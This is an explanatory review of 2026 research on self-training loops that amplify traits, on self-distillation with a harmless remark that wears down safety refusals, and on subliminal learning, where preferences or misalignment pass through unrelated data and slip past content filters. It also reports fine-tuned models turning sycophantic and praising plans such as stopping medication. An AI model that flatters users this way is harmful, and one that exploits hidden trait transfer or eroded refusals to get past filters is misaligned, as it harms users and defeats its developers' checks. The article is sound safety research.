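The seven traits were sycophancy, misalignment (here learned from examples of risky financial advice), hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a superstitious faith in luck, a mystical style called "bliss", and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. For each trait, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of model-written examples to produce a seed model, which then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. In each reset round, the researchers trained the original model on the latest answers, and the resulting model wrote the answers for the next round. In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, such as the news that a teenager had won a science competition.

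GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if its trait score in any round from the fourth on was at least 15 points above the seed model's. A run whose seed model scored above 85 on the trait could therefore never count. Because one high round was enough, a run could also qualify by chance.

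Only 12 of the 270 runs with documents met the threshold: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the outcome. With Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew when each round used 30 documents, but held steady or faded with 50. In the question-and-answer version, faith in luck grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples, but almost disappeared by round 6 when it had trained on 26.

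Larger datasets made the traits steadier. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score barely moved, and in another test the trait lasted 20 rounds without growing. This suggests that much of the growth seen with smaller datasets came from chance. A sample of 30 answers can easily contain more of a trait than the model usually shows, and the next model learns from that sample.

Roe and colleagues also used new random seeds to rerun cases in which a trait had grown. In some reruns they kept the original seed model, and in others they trained a new one with the same settings.

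| Trait | Grew again with the same seed model | Grew again with a new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, reset rounds | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, carried-over rounds | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The right-hand column may understate how often amplification occurs. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples was enough to move the seed model from the lowest of five target levels to the middle one. Many of the new seed models therefore never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. When the reruns used the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in more than half of them, so its growth was not just chance.

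When traits did grow, the text usually became incoherent. Models with faith in luck ended up writing almost only emojis, and hopeless ones repeated the same apology. Roe and colleagues call this a natural deterrent, because an incoherent model is of little use. Sycophancy is an exception in their results. Sycophantic models repeated the same forms of praise but stayed fluent, and they applauded plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Users are also more likely to reward flattery than incoherent text.

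### Preference training with carried-over weights

Traits grew much more reliably when the researchers switched to DPO, which they tested on Qwen3-4B. This time, each round built on the one before. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Nobody judged the answers, so the setup stands in for users who always prefer the newest version.

Bliss and faith in luck both rose over the rounds under a wide range of settings, and in some runs they reached an extreme. Contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The range of likely next words initially widened as the traits got stronger, so sharpening, which narrows that range, doesn't explain the growth.

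When the researchers reset the weights each round, the growth mostly vanished. The score still rose in only one setup, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and it stopped rising after the second round.

DPO's loss function alone doesn't explain why resetting helped so much. Let d be the log-odds that a model gives an answer with the trait, minus the same log-odds for the original model. If DPO ran until its loss could fall no further, each round would change d as follows:

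carried-over rounds: new d = (1 + 1/β) × old d

reset rounds: new d = (1/β) × old d

β controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its weights at the start of the round. Roe and colleagues used values from 0.025 to 0.4. At β = 0.1, a round would multiply d by 11 if the weights were carried over and by 10 if they were reset, so resetting would make little difference.

Their training must have stopped far short of that point, which is plausible because the model saw only 40 to 160 pairs per round in the main runs, each once. Short training limits how much a model's score can change in a round. If the limit is 5 points per round and the original model scores 20, five carried-over rounds can raise the score to 45, while five reset rounds leave it at 25. Resetting is therefore a reasonable precaution, as Roe and colleagues suggest, but it might protect less well against a trait if each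 round were much longer.

### Refusals worn down by a harmless remark

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used self-distillation with added context, the method behind Cursor's coding hints for Composer 2.5. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a prompt with something added to it. The other, the student, receives only the prompt and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The teacher generates the answer in the off-policy version, and the student generates it in the on-policy version. Because the two copies share weights, every update to the student also changes the teacher.

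The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The added remark was "Excellent", "I like Owls" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request". The model wrote one answer, trained on it and moved to the next prompt, so each update was a small round that carried over to the next. The researchers then tested the models on other harmful requests, including the 440 in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, where a judge model classifies each response as refusal or compliance.

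The off-policy version with "Excellent" had the strongest effect. Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. This took only four passes over the 20 prompts (80 updates) for Phi-4 and six (120 updates) for Qwen3. "I like Owls" brought Phi-4 to 89%. The on-policy version had a weaker effect, raising compliance to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", and to 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls".

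Several controls narrow down the cause:

- With "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed close to its starting level.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's first 20 answers, all of them safe, slightly lowered compliance.
- When the researchers froze the teacher at its original weights, compliance didn't rise.
- Scores on school mathematics and on following instructions stayed about the same, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the loss of refusals. Tests of general ability would not have revealed it either.

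In a more realistic version, Qwen3-8B played a user who reacted to the model's answers or stated a preference about style. Compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The simulated user praised refusals at first, but its instructions for reacting to answers allowed only positive feedback, so it would have praised harmful answers too. This makes it less surprising that compliance grew once it began.

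The effect also increased with model size. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance with harmful requests fell slightly in the smallest and rose by 64 points in the largest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that larger models respond more strongly to added context, which gives self-distillation a larger difference to learn. Part of the trend may be because the smaller models tended to refuse less at the start and so had less room to get worse. The effect also seems to level off among the largest models, since compliance rose by 66 points in the 14-billion-parameter model in the main experiment.

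### How small differences could add up

A small difference between teacher and student can grow large if the teacher is updated along with the student. Suppose a model begins a compliant answer to a harmful request 1% of the time, and adding a remark multiplies the odds of this by 1.1. A student that perfectly matches a frozen teacher given the remark ends at 1.1%, however long it trains. If the teacher is instead the updated student with the remark added again, the odds are multiplied by 1.1 at every update. After 80 updates, the model begins a compliant answer 95% of the time.

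Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose something similar. They found that the trained model's answers differed from the original's mostly in the first few tokens, where earlier research located much of the effect of safety training. If a refusal depends mainly on how an answer begins, a small change to those tokens can determine the rest of the answer.

The researchers' own measurements don't fully fit this explanation, though. When they added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the prompts, the original models complied no more often than before, and in some cases less. If the first update copied the remark's effect on compliance, it should have made the model no less safe. Perhaps the remarks changed the opening words in a way that didn't yet affect whether the model refused, or their effect reversed as the model changed. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis and don't determine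 which remarks cause the problem.

### Four possible reasons for the disagreement

Carried-over weights are the most obvious difference between this loop and the standard one that Roe and colleagues used, but they aren't enough to cause growth. When Roe and colleagues carried the weights over without preference pairs, Qwen3-4B trained on its own documents showed no amplification, and hopelessness grew in about the same pattern as with reset weights. In the frozen-teacher control, the student's weights also carried over, and compliance still didn't rise.

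The added remark keeps the teacher slightly different from the student. Without it, both copies would assign the same probabilities to every token, so the loss and its gradient would be zero and nothing would change. Preference training also keeps changing the model, because it keeps pushing it away from the original. Ordinary fine-tuning stops changing a model that already matches its data. This is the best explanation of why the results differ. A trait or a loss of refusals grew reliably when each round pushed the model past where the previous round had ended and the weights kept the change.

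The effect also depended on the training prompts. In early tests, random harmless prompts did not produce it, but mixing in a few harmful ones did. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after off-policy training with "Excellent".

| Harmful prompts among the 20 | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 26% |
| 20 | 97% | 94% |
| 15 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 84% | 94% |
| 5 | 72% | 90% |

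The on-policy version was less consistent. With five harmful prompts, Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 14%. Harmless prompts chosen to produce the effect also raised off-policy compliance, to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. Those models scored only 24% and 21% on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark, which measures how harmful an answer is, so they often complied without giving detailed harmful help.

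The choice of checkpoint made the numbers larger but probably didn't create the effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded models that produced garbled text in more than 5% of answers. From the rest, they reported the checkpoint with the highest combined score for harmful compliance on a validation set. Their figures therefore show how unsafe a model could get before it broke down, which may be worse than where a developer would stop. They appear to have chosen the control models the same way, and those didn't become less safe. Roe and colleagues also used each run's highest later score and still found little growth.

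The two studies also measured different kinds of behaviour. Roe and colleagues' models had learned most of their traits from a few dozen examples, whereas the 14-billion-parameter models already complied with more than a quarter of the requests on SORRY-Bench. Weakening a refusal may be easier than strengthening a newly learned personality, because the model can already write the answer it refuses to give. Applying self-distillation with a remark to the seven traits, or preference training to refusals, would test this.

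### Traits in data that never mention them

In these loops, a reader could often see the trait or the harmful answer in the training data once it had grown. A trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. That copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

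Subliminal learning is close to self-distillation with a remark, in which one copy of a model writes with extra context and another learns from the output without seeing that context. The main difference is that the teacher in subliminal learning has the trait from the start.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a preference too. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction.

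Training on the dolphin lover's paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and training on the eagle lover's raised the preference for eagles by 11.1. The gains for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the result for owls could have been chance. In another test, the dolphin lover paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. The paraphrases kept the insults, but training on them still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. In the same test with eagles, the preference rose by 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a model that hadn't been told to love the animals had no clear effect, so mentioning the animals wasn't enough to cause the change.

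The researchers found only a handful of sentences in which the paraphrase had softened an insult. They can't rule out subtler differences in meaning, and no human independently checked the paraphrases. The experiment also covers only one model and one harmless kind of preference.

Student models may pick up the topic of a teacher's preference more than the attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, on numbers from teachers, which were copies of the model told either to love cats or to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat 42% of the time and students of cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude came through more clearly for the colour crimson, which was named as a favourite 65% of the time by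 students of teachers that loved it and 3% by students of teachers that hated it.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest how numbers can carry a preference. Instructing a model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, known as a steering vector. The shift affects everything the model writes, including the numbers it chooses. A student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students gained almost none of the preference.

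This would also explain why the effect is strongest between copies of the same model, since other models represent the same concept in different directions. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained another copy of Qwen and a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats. The Qwen copy named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama model did so in only a few percent. A model that writes its own training data is therefore the most exposed to this effect.

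A subliminal trait seems to fade slowly over repeated rounds. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed one through ten generations of models. The share of answers that expressed it fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. The original model expressed it in none of 300 answers. The trait declined less in a measurement of the models' internal activations than in their answers, so a test based only on answers could underestimate how much of it remained.

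### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect depends on training with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The rank of a LoRA update is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA update trains 64,000.

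Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number sequences per experiment and found that preferences passed most strongly at middle ranks, though the best rank depended on the animal. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models.

Feng and colleagues replied in November that the comparison had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. After they tuned the rate for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. At the higher ranks, repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect as using more data.

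They suggest that the preference is a simple way to account for the numbers. A student with few adjustable weights has to use it, while one with many can memorise a small dataset instead. Memorising gets harder as the number of different examples grows, so the student with many weights eventually uses the preference too.

This disproves the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA, but the effect is less dependable than one would expect from the 87%, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer. When they instead chose the rates at which the student best predicted new number sequences, as a developer might, the preference for cats still passed to the student at low ranks, but the preferences for owls and dogs barely did.

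Nief and colleagues also found that the preference largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. For wolves at rank 32, the rate was 50.4% with the same system prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. This finding still stands, because the November experiments used the same default system prompt for both training and testing.

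It is unclear how the dispute applies to the paraphrase result, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's undisclosed fine-tuning method, as the 2022 GPT-3 study had.

### What a content filter can and can't catch

A filter that checks the training data can remove a trait only if it shows up in the text. It would probably catch most of the traits in Roe and colleagues' study, since their models wrote openly about luck or hopelessness. It could also stop self-distillation on harmful prompts if it checked every new answer, because the model began complying with those prompts during training. Checking only the first batch would miss the problem, since all of those answers were safe. With the specially chosen harmless prompts, even a check at every step might find nothing wrong.

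Subliminal traits are even harder to filter out. If a filter can't distinguish paraphrases by a model that loves dolphins from other paraphrases, it leaves the model's influence in the data. Going back to a copy of the model from before it picked up an unwanted trait doesn't necessarily help either, because training that copy on the filtered data can pass the trait to it. This is close to what happened in the subliminal learning experiments.

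Better filters help when the data contain hidden clues. Earlier researchers had taken answers from a model told to favour Catholicism and tried to remove every trace of that preference. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated a new set and filtered it with a different judge, students trained at rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often. The rest of the effect came either from clues that this judge also missed or from patterns with no visible meaning.

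The same data can have a strong effect in one training run and almost none in another, so Feng and colleagues recommend that audits also consider how a developer will use the data. Changing the training method may also help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that modified fine-tuning reduced the transfer of preferences through numbers and written reasoning while preserving much of what the student was supposed to learn. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Such a test can find a trait that leaves no trace in the data, but only if the developer thinks to test for it.
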